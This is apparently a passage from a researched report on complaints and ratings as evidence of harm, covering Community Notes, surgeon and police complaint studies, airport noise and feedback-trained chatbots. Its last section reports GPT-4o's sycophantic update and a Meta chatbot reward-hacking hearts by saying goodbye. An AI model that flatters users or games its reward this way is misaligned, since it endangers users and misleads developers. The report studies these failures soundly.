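For note A, the predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.4) = 0.9 on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.4) = 0.1 on the right. These match the observed rates, so the factors account for the gap between the two sides and leave an intercept of 0.30. Note B's support doesn't depend on side, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45. B has the higher intercept despite having nine fewer helpful ratings.

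If only people on the left had rated a third note, and all of them found it helpful, the algorithm could fit their ratings with a high note intercept, a strongly negative note factor, or some of each. It penalises large values, and intercepts more heavily than factors, so it attributes most of the praise to politics. If the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy, the combination with the smallest penalty that makes up the 0.8 between the mean and a perfect rating is an intercept of 0.13 and a factor of −0.67. That intercept is far below the threshold, even though every rater found the note helpful.

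The formula is less strict than a rule requiring a majority on each side. In the simplified example, a note's intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.2. A note with 100% support on the left and 30% on the right would therefore score 0.45, the same as note B. The real system adds checks, including a limit on how extreme a note's factor can be. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, explains that it also blocks notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised, even if most are positive. Purnell adds that one-sided support doesn't always mean the other side objects, because sometimes only one side has rated the note.

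### Republican and Democratic posts under the same rule

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used this system to study differences between the parties. They examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called a post misleading. They inferred each poster's party from the accounts the poster was connected to, and used a language model to read the poster's tweets when two methods disagreed.

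| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
| Share of those notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

The ratio of 2.3 is the product of the other two, apart from rounding. Volunteers proposed more notes on Republicans' posts, and a larger share of those notes passed.

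Proposed notes alone are weak evidence, because a prominent politician's opponents can propose hundreds of them. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 reached helpful status. The bridging rule is a better test because it rejects most notes that only one side supports. If the proposed notes mostly concerned Republicans because Democratic volunteers outnumbered Republican ones and targeted their opponents, the rule should reduce the imbalance. Instead, Republicans' posts received 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of the helpful ones.

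This makes it unlikely that a surplus of Democratic volunteers caused the whole gap. Professional fact-checkers did not decide which notes passed. Renault and colleagues also checked whether the gap arose because Republicans posted more, but Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the". The odds that a proposed note would pass were still 63% higher for Republicans' posts after adjusting for topic, number of followers, verified status and how often the person tweeted.

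The difference between 10% and 7% may still depend on who proposes notes. Suppose volunteers propose 1,000 notes on each party's posts and 10% of each set pass. If hostile volunteers then add 500 notes on Democrats' posts that all fail, the Democratic rate falls to 6.7%, even though the posts are the same. Counting helpful notes instead avoids this problem, but the count depends on how many misleading posts the volunteers find. If skilled volunteers look harder at Republicans' posts, or those posts reach more people, the volunteers will catch more of the misleading ones.

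The rule itself could also affect the parties unequally. A misleading post may go without a note because its supporters reject every correction, and one party's supporters may do this more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, point out that users are more likely to delete posts that receive helpful notes. A study that collects posts later will miss some of them, which could distort the comparison if the two parties' supporters delete posts at different rates.

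*Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, an older study that didn't rely on volunteers' objections, found a difference between the parties in the same direction. It counted links in politicians' posts to websites that independent databases rated untrustworthy. By one database's ratings, such sites received 5.9% of Republican politicians' links in 2016–2018 and 11.3% in 2020–2022, compared with 0.8% and 0.3% for Democrats. A critic could dispute the database's ratings, and a politician can link to a false article to criticise it. But this study has different weaknesses from the analysis of Community Notes, so their agreement makes it more likely that the parties really differed in how much misleading material they shared, though the exact ratio is much less certain.

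A party difference in misleading posts doesn't necessarily extend to other kinds of bad conduct. Chang and colleagues found more toxicity among Democratic politicians, although their data came from an earlier period. Misleading posts also vary in how much damage they do, but a false claim about a film's earnings counts the same as one about insulin if both get a helpful note.

### Where agreement across parties fails

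Bridging is slow because enough people with different views must rate each note. Purnell reports that notes that reached a verdict took a median of about six hours, and a tenth of them took about 45 hours or more. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* concludes from more than a year of data that the system often responds too slowly to misinformation that spreads quickly. If a developer waited for cross-party agreement before investigating a dangerous medical reply, more people could be hurt in the meantime.

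Most objections never receive a verdict. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings and found that X showed only about one in ten. The proportion was lower for notes on prominent politicians, popular accounts, divisive issues and recent elections in the US, Britain, France and Germany. This follows from the design, since X won't show even an accurate note if one side refuses to rate it helpful. X's choice of threshold and penalties determines how much divisive material goes uncorrected.

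Even a claim that is easy to check may go unanswered. *Why X's Community Notes is struggling* describes a rumour that one update of a Los Angeles vote count had added no votes for a candidate named Pratt. No note appeared, even though the county's records showed votes for every candidate in every update and a prosecutor aligned with Donald Trump's movement publicly called the rumour false.

A missing note is therefore much weaker evidence than a note that passes. Suppose X shows notes on 15% of misleading posts and 1% of accurate ones. A note would multiply the odds that a post is misleading by 15, while a missing note would lower them by only about 14%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report earlier research in which notes that passed tended to agree with professional fact-checkers, which supports treating them as good evidence. But a developer can't conclude that posts without notes are accurate.

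People in both parties can also miss the same problem. People don't learn about drug interactions from either party's politics, so pharmacists who all vote the same way would judge the warfarin reply far better than a politically balanced panel of patients.

Bridging can also overrule a small group whose members come from both camps. Suppose the ten people in the sore-knee example take warfarin and make up 10% of the raters on the left and 10% on the right. They support a note warning that reply A is dangerous, and everyone else calls the note unnecessary. With an overall mean of 0.2, the note's intercept is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, far below the threshold, even though its support does not depend on party. The algorithm cannot record that the ten could bleed, whereas a worst-group rule could give their objection full weight.

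Agreement across parties may reflect a shared prejudice. Pofcher and colleagues matched 3,161 news videos about LGBTQ+ issues with videos of similar length and date on other subjects from the same channel. The LGBTQ+ videos drew a higher proportion of dislikes on Fox News, CNN and MSNBC, and the difference was smallest on MSNBC. Some viewers may have disliked the events in a report or the way the channel covered them, and each channel attracts viewers from more than one party. Still, if hostility towards a minority is common in both parties, a rule that rewards shared disapproval will treat that hostility as evidence of a fault.

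The meaning of "both sides" also varies between countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the algorithm's scale with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries. They tested how well an account's political position predicted the side of the scale on which notes on its posts would fall. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.81, ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. The scale mostly followed the division between left and right, but in some countries, including Japan and Brazil, it also reflected attitudes towards elites. A note that passes in Brazil may therefore have won agreement across a different divide from one that passes in Britain.

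People can exploit the rule as well. *Community Notes by X* argues that an individual user would struggle to get a note shown, but that motivated users can fairly easily keep one below the threshold. A small group may also be able to get a note shown, because a note can qualify with as few as five ratings. The post mentions an anecdote about Ukrainian activists who coordinate their ratings to do this. A reader of the post suggests that someone who cares only about one foreign conflict could vote with the left or the right on unrelated subjects, to look like a supporter from the other political side when the conflict comes up.

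X scores notes twice to improve its pool of raters. After the first round, it drops people whose ratings often failed to match the outcome. This removes careless raters, but it also gives people a reason to guess what others will say. An expert who correctly rejects popular notes could lose influence. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) instead proposes giving better raters more weight within the model, to reduce the number of ratings needed and make manipulation harder. Any such method still needs a definition of a good rater that doesn't simply reward agreement with the crowd.

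### AI note writers

In 2025, X began letting developers submit notes written by AI, which human volunteers rate in the usual way. Purnell, writing for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, compared these notes with human-written ones from September 2025 to March 2026. The AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to all users | 18.0% | 8.9% |
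| Rated helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Political notes shown | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| "Argumentative or biased", among "not helpful" ratings | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| "Note not needed", among "not helpful" ratings | 50.6% | 42.4% |

AI notes did better than human notes on every topic Purnell examined, and they cited more sources. Raters who rejected them were less likely to complain of bias or speculation, which suggests that a neutral tone helped the notes gain support from both sides.

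But the AI and human writers didn't write about the same posts. AI accounts may have picked claims that were easier to correct, even within a topic such as politics. The success rate among notes with a verdict also leaves out notes that the polarisation filter blocked or that too few people rated. A fairer test would have AI and human writers write notes on the same randomly chosen posts. Until someone runs that test, the results show that AI accounts are good at producing notes that pass, but not that their notes prevent more harm.

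The complaint that a note wasn't needed points to a weakness in judging what deserves an objection. In one of Purnell's examples, an AI account correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. In another, it stated that a public figure had been at a conference in Germany, although the post was about what people had discussed there. Both notes were accurate, but neither post had misled anyone about those facts. X's interface lets AI accounts write notes only on posts they label misleading, so an account that finds nothing wrong cannot record that judgment.

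Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which Purnell estimates took about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time. The AI accounts still needed only 304 ratings for each note that X showed, compared with 908 for human writers. Purnell therefore suggests sending more raters to notes by accounts with good records, which he estimates could roughly double the number of AI notes that appear. The estimate depends on notes with few ratings doing as well as notes that already have a verdict, but volunteers may have skipped the notes with few ratings because they were less useful.

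Seven of the 24 active accounts wrote roughly three quarters of the AI notes. The operators and their models are mostly unknown, and Purnell warns that a small number of operators could introduce a consistent slant. The bridging rule would block many openly partisan notes, but it can't detect bias in an account's choice of posts to correct. An operator could write fair and accurate notes only on one party's mistakes, and every note might pass. Anyone who then counted the notes would find a partisan asymmetry that the operator had created.

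### Training models on agreement across parties

If bridging scores can select good notes, a developer may want to train a model to get high ones. Hall suggests a related approach for political slant, in which companies would regularly survey small groups of users and train AI systems to predict their reactions. The predictions could then serve as a test for other models. According to Harrison, Hall doesn't think AI can yet predict users' perceptions accurately enough for this.

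A developer could also use something like the note intercept as the reward in RLHF. The reward model would then predict a reply's support after adjusting for raters' politics, rather than how often the reply would win a comparison. This should weaken the incentive to flatter whichever political camp supplies the most ratings. In the Community Notes example, note A has more ordinary approval than note B (74 to 65), but note B has the higher intercept.

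The developer would first need overlapping ratings. The algorithm can place people on a political scale only because each volunteer rates many notes and different volunteers rate the same ones. A chatbot user typically rates only a few replies that nobody else has seen, so the developer can't tell whether an isolated thumbs-down comes from a usual supporter or a usual opponent. The developer could pay a panel to rate a shared set of replies, with each member rating enough of them to reveal a pattern. For a product used worldwide, the developer would need panels in many countries and would have to decide which divisions each panel should represent.

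Training would also exploit the score's weaknesses more than X does when it chooses among finished notes. A model could learn that sourced, cautious answers score well with both camps, which would often be an improvement. It could also learn to avoid any true statement that one camp dislikes. Suppose a user asks whether a candidate's claim about vote fraud is correct. A clear answer might get 95% approval on one side and 15% on the other, an average of 55%, while a vague answer about the importance of fair elections gets 70% on both. A model trained to maximise the score would give the vague answer, even if the county's records showed that the claim was false.

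## Complaint records checked against outcomes

County records can show that a claim about vote counts is false, whatever people think of a chatbot's answer about it. Most feedback on AI comes without such a record. A log of thumbs-down clicks contains the reply and the click, but not whether the user was later injured or lost money. Hospitals and cities often have records of both complaints and outcomes, because one office takes complaints while another records injuries or pays damages. Researchers can match the two sets of records to check complaints against outcomes.

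### Complaints about surgeons

The New York malpractice study measured how many injured patients had made a claim. Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues (2017), in *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk*, instead tested whether surgeons who attracted complaints had more patients with complications. They studied 32,125 adults who had operations at seven US academic medical centres between 2011 and 2013. For each patient, they looked up complaints about the surgeon from the 24 months before the operation, then checked a national surgical database for complications in the 30 days after it, such as infections, pneumonia and strokes.

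Patients and families made the complaints without being asked. Vanderbilt University runs the system that collects and scores them. More than 140 hospitals used it in 2017. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *PARS Process*, software screens the reports, trained staff code each complaint by type, and the university checks the coders' reliability twice a year. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* describes 34 types, such as complaints about communication, treatment and billing. A doctor's score usually draws on four years of complaints and gives more weight to recent and severe ones.

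Of the patients in the study, 10.9% had a complication. After the researchers adjusted for characteristics of the patients, surgeons and operations that affect risk, the complication rate was 13.9% higher for patients whose surgeons were in the quarter with the most complaints than for those whose surgeons were in the quarter with the fewest. If 100 in every 1,000 patients in the low-complaint group had a complication, about 114 in every 1,000 in the high-complaint group would. A patient who learned that her surgeon had many complaints would therefore have little reason to expect a complication, but a hospital with thousands of patients might prevent many complications by finding out why the rates differ.

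The statistical evidence for any link is also fairly weak. The estimated odds ratio for complaints and complications was 1.0063, with a margin of error from 1.0004 to 1.0123, which barely excludes 1, the value that would mean no relationship. Vanderbilt's patient advocacy centre, which Cooper directs and which runs the scoring system, funded the research, though according to the paper it had no role in the design or analysis.

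In Medical Xpress' *Patient complaints can identify surgeons with higher rates of bad surgical outcomes* (2017), Gerald Hickson, one of the researchers, says the difference in complication rates could represent more than 350,000 avoidable complications a year across 27 million US operations. This figure seems to come from applying the difference to every operation. If a quarter of patients had surgeons from the group with the most complaints, and the complication rate was otherwise about 10%, the difference would account for fewer than 100,000 complications a year.

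### Why rude surgeons might have more complications

The complaints came before the operation, so anger about its complications can't explain the link. But a surgeon may have received complaints because earlier patients had complications. Complaints would then still help predict future complications, though rudeness would not necessarily cause those complications.

Cooper thinks rudeness may do damage directly. He told Medical Xpress that an anaesthetist insulted by a surgeon may hesitate to speak up during the next operation, and a nurse may stop asking for safety checks that the surgeon always ignores. Patient Safety Solutions' *Relation of Complaints about Physicians to Outcomes* (2017) summarises a commentary on the study that suggested another explanation. Surgeons with poor social skills may end up with weaker teams, so their patients could do worse even if the surgeons operate well.

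The same group later looked for more direct evidence about teamwork by using reports from nurses and other coworkers instead of patients' complaints. Their study, *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications* (Cooper, Spain and colleagues), covered 13,653 patients of 202 surgeons at two hospitals.

| Coworker reports about the surgeon in the previous 36 months | Patients | Patients with a complication | Increase over surgeons with no reports | Increase after adjustment |
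|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,916 | 10.7% | – | – |
| 1–3 | 2,650 | 12.6% | 18% | 14.3% |
| 4 or more | 2,087 | 14.1% | 32% | 11.9% |

Before adjustment, the surgeons with the most reports seem clearly the worst. But they also had sicker patients, more contaminated wounds and longer operations. After adjustment for such differences, surgeons with four or more reports did no worse than those with one to three. Deaths, repeat operations and readmissions did not differ significantly between the groups. The study supports a link between colleagues' reports and complications, but it doesn't show that each additional report means more danger.

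A surgeon may receive no complaints even when some patients have complications. *The Postsurgical Clavien–Dindo Classification in Minor Surgery Can Improve Perception and Communication* compared recorded complications of eyelid surgery with what patients and surgeons said a week after the operation. The outcome still counted as satisfactory in about half of the cases with a recorded complication. Surgeons were dissatisfied much more often than patients, perhaps because they recognised complications that patients took for normal healing.

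### Allegations against Chicago police

When someone wins or settles a civil rights lawsuit against a Chicago police officer, the city pays. *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2018) uses these payouts to test whether civilians' allegations predict serious misconduct. It covers more than 50,000 allegations, including verbal abuse, wrongful arrest and excessive force. Investigators had upheld only 2.4% of them. The paper scores officers using allegations from 2002 to 2008, then counts the lawsuits and payouts involving those officers from 2009 to 2014.

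Officers in violent districts probably have more hostile encounters than officers in quiet ones. The average number of allegations per officer ranged from 0.17 to 0.62 a year across districts. Rozema and Schanzenbach therefore compared each officer with others in the same district and half-year, controlling for age and experience. They had no data on assignments within a district, so an officer who patrolled its most dangerous streets could still look worse than a colleague on quieter ones.

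They tested the size of this problem by following officers who changed districts. If local conditions explained an officer's record, the record should have changed after the move. Instead, each extra allegation predicted from officers' records elsewhere corresponded to about one extra allegation in the new district (0.98, with a margin of error of about a third). This suggests that the scores mostly reflected the officers rather than their districts.

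The researchers also corrected for exposure in the later period. An officer who left the force in 2010 had less time to be sued than one who stayed until 2014, so they multiplied each score by the number of half-years the officer served. For a chatbot reply, the equivalent measure is the number of people who read it.

### Empirical Bayes: adjusting for luck

Even among officers with the same assignment, some will receive more allegations by chance. Empirical Bayes estimation deals with this by moving each officer's rate towards the average, a step called shrinkage. The less data there is on an officer, the further the estimate moves:

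estimated excess = observed excess × reliability.

The excess is the difference between an officer's rate of allegations and the rate expected for someone in the same circumstances. In a simple version of the method,

reliability = B / (B + W/n),

where B is the variance between officers' underlying rates, W is the variance between half-years for the same officer, and n is the number of half-years observed. With more half-years, chance variation averages out and reliability approaches 1.

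In Chicago, differences between officers made up about 21% of the total variance in allegations, so we set B to 0.21 and W to 0.79. The table applies these values to three invented officers whose expected rate is the citywide average of 0.16 allegations per half-year.

| Officer | Half-years observed | Allegations | Observed rate | Reliability | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
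| B | 14 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

A's observed rate exceeds the average by 1.00 − 0.16 = 0.84. Multiplying this by 0.21 gives 0.18, and adding back the average gives an estimated rate of 0.34. B's observed rate is only half of A's, but B has the higher estimate because seven allegations in seven years are much less likely to be bad luck than one in six months. C's clean record is also weak evidence because it covers only six months.

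A developer could apply the same shrinkage method to objection rates. If one of a reply's three readers clicked thumbs-down, the method would move the reply's estimated objection rate most of the way to the average for similar replies. If 300 of 900 independent readers did, the estimate would hardly move. Shrinkage corrects for small numbers, but not for a bias that affects all the readers. If the 300 clicks came from members of one forum who shared a grudge, the estimate would still hardly move, as if the grudge were a reliable property of the reply.

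### Which officers cost the city money

Among the 80% of officers with the lowest scores, those with a moderate number of allegations were no more likely to be sued than those with none. The risk rose sharply among the worst 5%. The worst 1% generated almost five times as many payouts and over four times the total damages, apparently compared with the average officer.

Rozema and Schanzenbach estimate that replacing the worst 1% of officers, about 120 people, with average officers would have saved the city just over $6 million in misconduct payouts between 2009 and 2014. The city paid nearly $50 million a year over that period, so the saving would have been about 2%. Allegations were good at identifying a small group to examine first, but most of the payouts involved other officers.

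Rozema and Schanzenbach checked whether police officers with many civilian allegations also got into trouble in other ways. The 1% with the worst allegation records later received about twice as many reports as average from supervisors and colleagues, for matters such as neglect of duty, and about four times as many reports about off-duty behaviour, such as drunk driving and domestic violence. Hard work is unlikely to explain either result, although some police organisations argue that allegations mainly show how hard an officer works, since someone who makes more arrests will anger more people.

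The Chicago records also provide evidence on whether complaints are more reliable when they are harder to file. Investigators dropped about 55% of allegations because the complainant did not sign a sworn statement, which carries a warning about perjury. If this requirement mainly removed false allegations, sworn allegations should have predicted lawsuits better than unsworn ones. Rozema and Schanzenbach found no significant difference, although splitting the data made the estimates less precise. A developer who replaces the thumbs-down button with a long report form may therefore lose many complaints without making the remaining ones more reliable.

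### Do payouts depend on complaints?

An outcome check is less convincing if complaints can influence the outcome. A lawyer who knew that an officer had 20 allegations might be keener to sue, and a jury that heard about them might award more. The officer's conduct would then lead to more payouts even if it was no worse than a colleague's.

Rozema and Schanzenbach give several reasons to think this effect was small. The public could not see the allegation records until December 2015, after the study period, so lawyers could not use them to choose cases. Courts gave lawyers only limited access to an officer's history after a case began, and seldom let juries hear about allegations that investigators had not upheld. Rozema and Schanzenbach also removed more than 3,000 allegations that had arisen from lawsuits.

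These precautions don't rule out every connection. The city could see its own records and might have settled more readily when an officer's history looked bad. People willing to file an allegation may also be more willing to sue. Comparing officers within a district removes part of this effect, but officers in the same district can still deal with different people.

Payouts also miss some harm. Racist verbal abuse may not violate a constitutional right, and lawyers who work for a share of the damages tend to avoid cases worth little money. A payout is therefore reasonable evidence that something serious happened, but many people harmed by officers will not appear in the data. The surgical complications are a better check in this respect, because the hospitals recorded them whether or not anyone complained or sued.

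### Airport noise and the repeat complainer

Patient Safety Solutions reports an Australian study in which 3% of doctors received 49% of all complaints. We would expect this if a few doctors behave much worse than the rest and many different patients notice. Most airport complaints, by contrast, come from a small number of people.

In 2015, Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received 8,760 noise complaints. *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (Dourado and Russell, 2016) reports that 6,852 of them came from one residence, an average of almost 19 a day. At Denver's airport, one person who lived 30 miles away made 3,555 of the year's 4,870 complaints. San Francisco's airport received 890,376 complaints from 9,561 callers.

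National figures show the same pattern. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns* reports that the agency received 26,390 complaints and inquiries from 6,947 people in 2025. A group of 168 repeat complainants sent 16,291 of these, or 62%, an average of 97 each. Everyone else sent an average of about 1.5 each.

Counting people instead of complaints can change which airport seems worst. Dallas Fort Worth had the most complaints in the FAA's figures, with 3,394, but only eight people made them. New York's JFK had 2,307 complaints from 123 people.

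If each of a repeat caller's complaints concerns a different flight, the number of calls may be a fair record of how often planes disturb that household. But it doesn't measure how many other households they disturb, and it also depends on how much time and patience the caller has. The FAA doesn't reply to repeat complaints, but it can pass on those that may involve a safety problem. In 2025, it forwarded 70 complaints to its local safety offices.

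### What a random survey can add

Writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, Dourado and Russell worry that a few persistent callers have pushed noise rules too far. Stricter rules can make aircraft burn more fuel and flights cost more. Dourado and Russell accept that their data can't identify the right noise standard, and their evidence that complaints influenced the rules is circumstantial.

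Their figures show that the number of complaints is a poor estimate of how many people are affected, but not that few people are affected. Suppose planes keep 3,000 people awake and three of them make 99% of the calls. The records would look almost the same if only those three were awake. To tell these cases apart, someone has to ask people who haven't complained.

For its Neighborhood Environmental Survey, published in 2021, the FAA surveyed a random sample of more than 10,000 people living near 20 US airports. Residents reported much more annoyance than older standards predicted. At an average noise level of 65 decibels, with night flights weighted more heavily, the older curve implied that about 12% of residents would be highly annoyed, but the survey's estimate was about two thirds. Annoyed people may have been more willing to return the questionnaire, but that seems unlikely to explain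 such a large difference.

Annoyance is still a reaction rather than an independent measure of harm. Annoyance at noise is closely related to the harm, though, because disturbed evenings and lost sleep are part of it. A random survey about the warfarin reply would also need to ask about later bleeding, since readers may not know that the advice was dangerous.

### Using complaint scores for review

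The surgeon and police studies could match complaints to outcomes because both kinds of record named the surgeon or officer. Patients and civilians had usually dealt directly with the person they described, and several complaints about one surgeon will often come from different patients, since few people have many operations with the same surgeon. Noise complaints are harder to match to outcomes. Almost a quarter of those sent to the FAA in 2025 did not give the type of aircraft, and no hospital or court records injuries by flight.

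For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a surgeon or officer may be a category of reply that many users receive, such as advice about combining medicines. A developer could count how many people object to each category, divide by the number who read it, and adjust rates based on few readers toward the overall average. A pharmacist could then review replies from the medical categories with unusually high rates and a random sample from the other medical categories. The developer would need to count objections separately if they came from people who had only seen a screenshot.

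Comparing medical replies with other medical replies, like comparing officers within a district, would reduce the chance of flagging a category merely because its users are frightened or ill. The Chicago results also suggest testing whether the relationship between complaints and harm is a straight line, since a complaint rate slightly above average may mean nothing.

Hospitals use Vanderbilt's scores to decide which doctors to speak to, not to punish them automatically. Albertini's *Beyond Press-Ganey* describes a programme in which trained colleagues met privately with doctors who had high risk scores, showed them how their complaints compared with other doctors', and asked them to reflect on the content of those complaints. Scores improved by more than 15% for 64% of these doctors, usually after three or four meetings.

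Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway. The programme chose doctors for their high scores, and some of those scores must have been high partly by chance, like officer A's observed rate. Such scores tend to fall over time even without a visit. The scores also measure complaints, so a doctor could lower their score by becoming more polite without operating more safely. To find out whether the visits protect patients, researchers would have to compare the visited surgeons' later complication rates with those of equally high-scoring surgeons who received no visit.

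## Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot in training can improve its score without becoming safer, just as a surgeon rated by complaints can. But the pressure to score well is far stronger in training, which adjusts the model thousands of times towards whatever earns a good score. OpenAI and Meta have both described the results of basing part of that score on users' clicks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

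In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that such behaviour can endanger users' mental health.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed,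 so the thumbs signal was probably one cause among several.

Before launch, the update generally did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update despite the testers' unease because users liked it.

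The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI defends the signal by saying that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". This can be true even if the lack of a thumbs-down is very weak evidence that a reply is good. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 replies are faulty and users click thumbs-down on 100 replies, 80 of them faulty. A thumbs-down then correctly identifies a faulty reply 80% of the time, but 4,920 faulty replies receive no click. A new version could eliminate all 100 clicks and still be faulty nearly as often. OpenAI mistakenly treated users' satisfaction as evidence that the update was safe to launch, even though flattery is a fault that tends to satisfy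 people.

Other objections then helped expose the problem. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback over that weekend, and in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanked everyone who had spoken up. The company doesn't say how much public criticism influenced the rollback. People may find flattery easier to recognise in a screenshot of someone else's conversation than in praise of their own ideas, which would explain why public complaints revealed a fault that private ratings had not.

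OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when live trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, though users can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that gives bad advice.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta's experiment with Love reactions shows more precisely what happens as developers give user feedback more influence. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), varying only the weight given to predicted Love reactions. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

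| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training changed the tone of the whole chatbot but added only about 28 hearts per 100,000 replies, a 28% increase from about 100 to 128. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

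The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by using a feature that accompanies good replies rather than by giving better replies. Users often send a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot learned to exploit it during training. In one case, the chatbot responded to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

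Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies. Many of these were probably polite offers of further help, but reply C in the sore-knee example protected people on warfarin by asking a question. The reward model was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so it could not have steered the chatbot away from friendly but inaccurate replies. Safety scores fell at both weights. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores highly for helpfulness, so that charm could not make up for a useless answer, but they had not yet tested this.

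### Four biases in user signals

*CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its developers at Meta trained classifiers to predict five signals, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user continued the conversation. They found four biases that made the predictions unsafe to optimise directly:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users tend to ignore a clarifying question and click thumbs-up on the answer that follows it. The classifier therefore favours long answers over questions.
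- **Flattery at the end.** Thumbs-up clicks are common when a conversation is ending and the chatbot is thanking the user or wishing them good night. The developers connect this bias with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative clicks differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can predict clicks by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
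- **Earlier turns.** Users may react to the conversation as a whole. The classifier then gives too much weight to how satisfied they already seemed and too little to the latest reply.

These biases can distort disapproval as well as praise. A user who has received two wrong answers may click thumbs-down on a third that is correct. Like Facebook's reaction weights, a reward that counts every click equally does not account for what each user was reacting to.

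The developers no longer considered the signals suitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, so they used them to help choose which of several finished replies should become training examples. This limits the damage, because training can't gradually produce new ways to raise the score. For this they kept only the classifiers for continuing the conversation and for thumbs-up, which had performed most consistently, and dropped the one for thumbs-down.

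On prompts from real users, the main reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50 to 65%. On internal testers' conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live trial, the breadth of engagement hardly changed (+0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%. The main reward model had learned from trained annotators' choices, so careful ratings can also mislead when a model is optimized too strongly for them. The developers now aim to keep this win rate near 60% and treat a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning.

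Removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the model. In one test, the developers deleted all emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

The live trials measured engagement, which is a poor test for harm because a character that persuaded a lonely user to stay up talking all night would count as a success.

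### Do written objections improve a model?

Users often explain in their next message what they disliked, which clicks don't show. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something that was missing. The researchers conclude that most negative feedback follows a poor answer, partly because they ruled out refusals as a major cause, but they did not independently check every answer.

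They then tested whether the content of these objections could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, using either the user's objection or the original question alone, and trained two small models on the rewritten answers. With data from one collection of chat logs, including the objections increased one model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple two-part questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, the same model's score fell from 28.0 to 23.4 and the other model's fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

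Learning to guess what dissatisfied users wanted may have made the models worse at following clear instructions. The training data also contained many errors. When the researchers compared their automatic method for finding feedback with their own labels, the method found only about 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, because the AI judges that score the answers often miss the improvement. In their experiments, described earlier, models fixed more faults when they could see an objection. The researchers then took the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the fault, and asked a strong language model to choose the better of the two answers.

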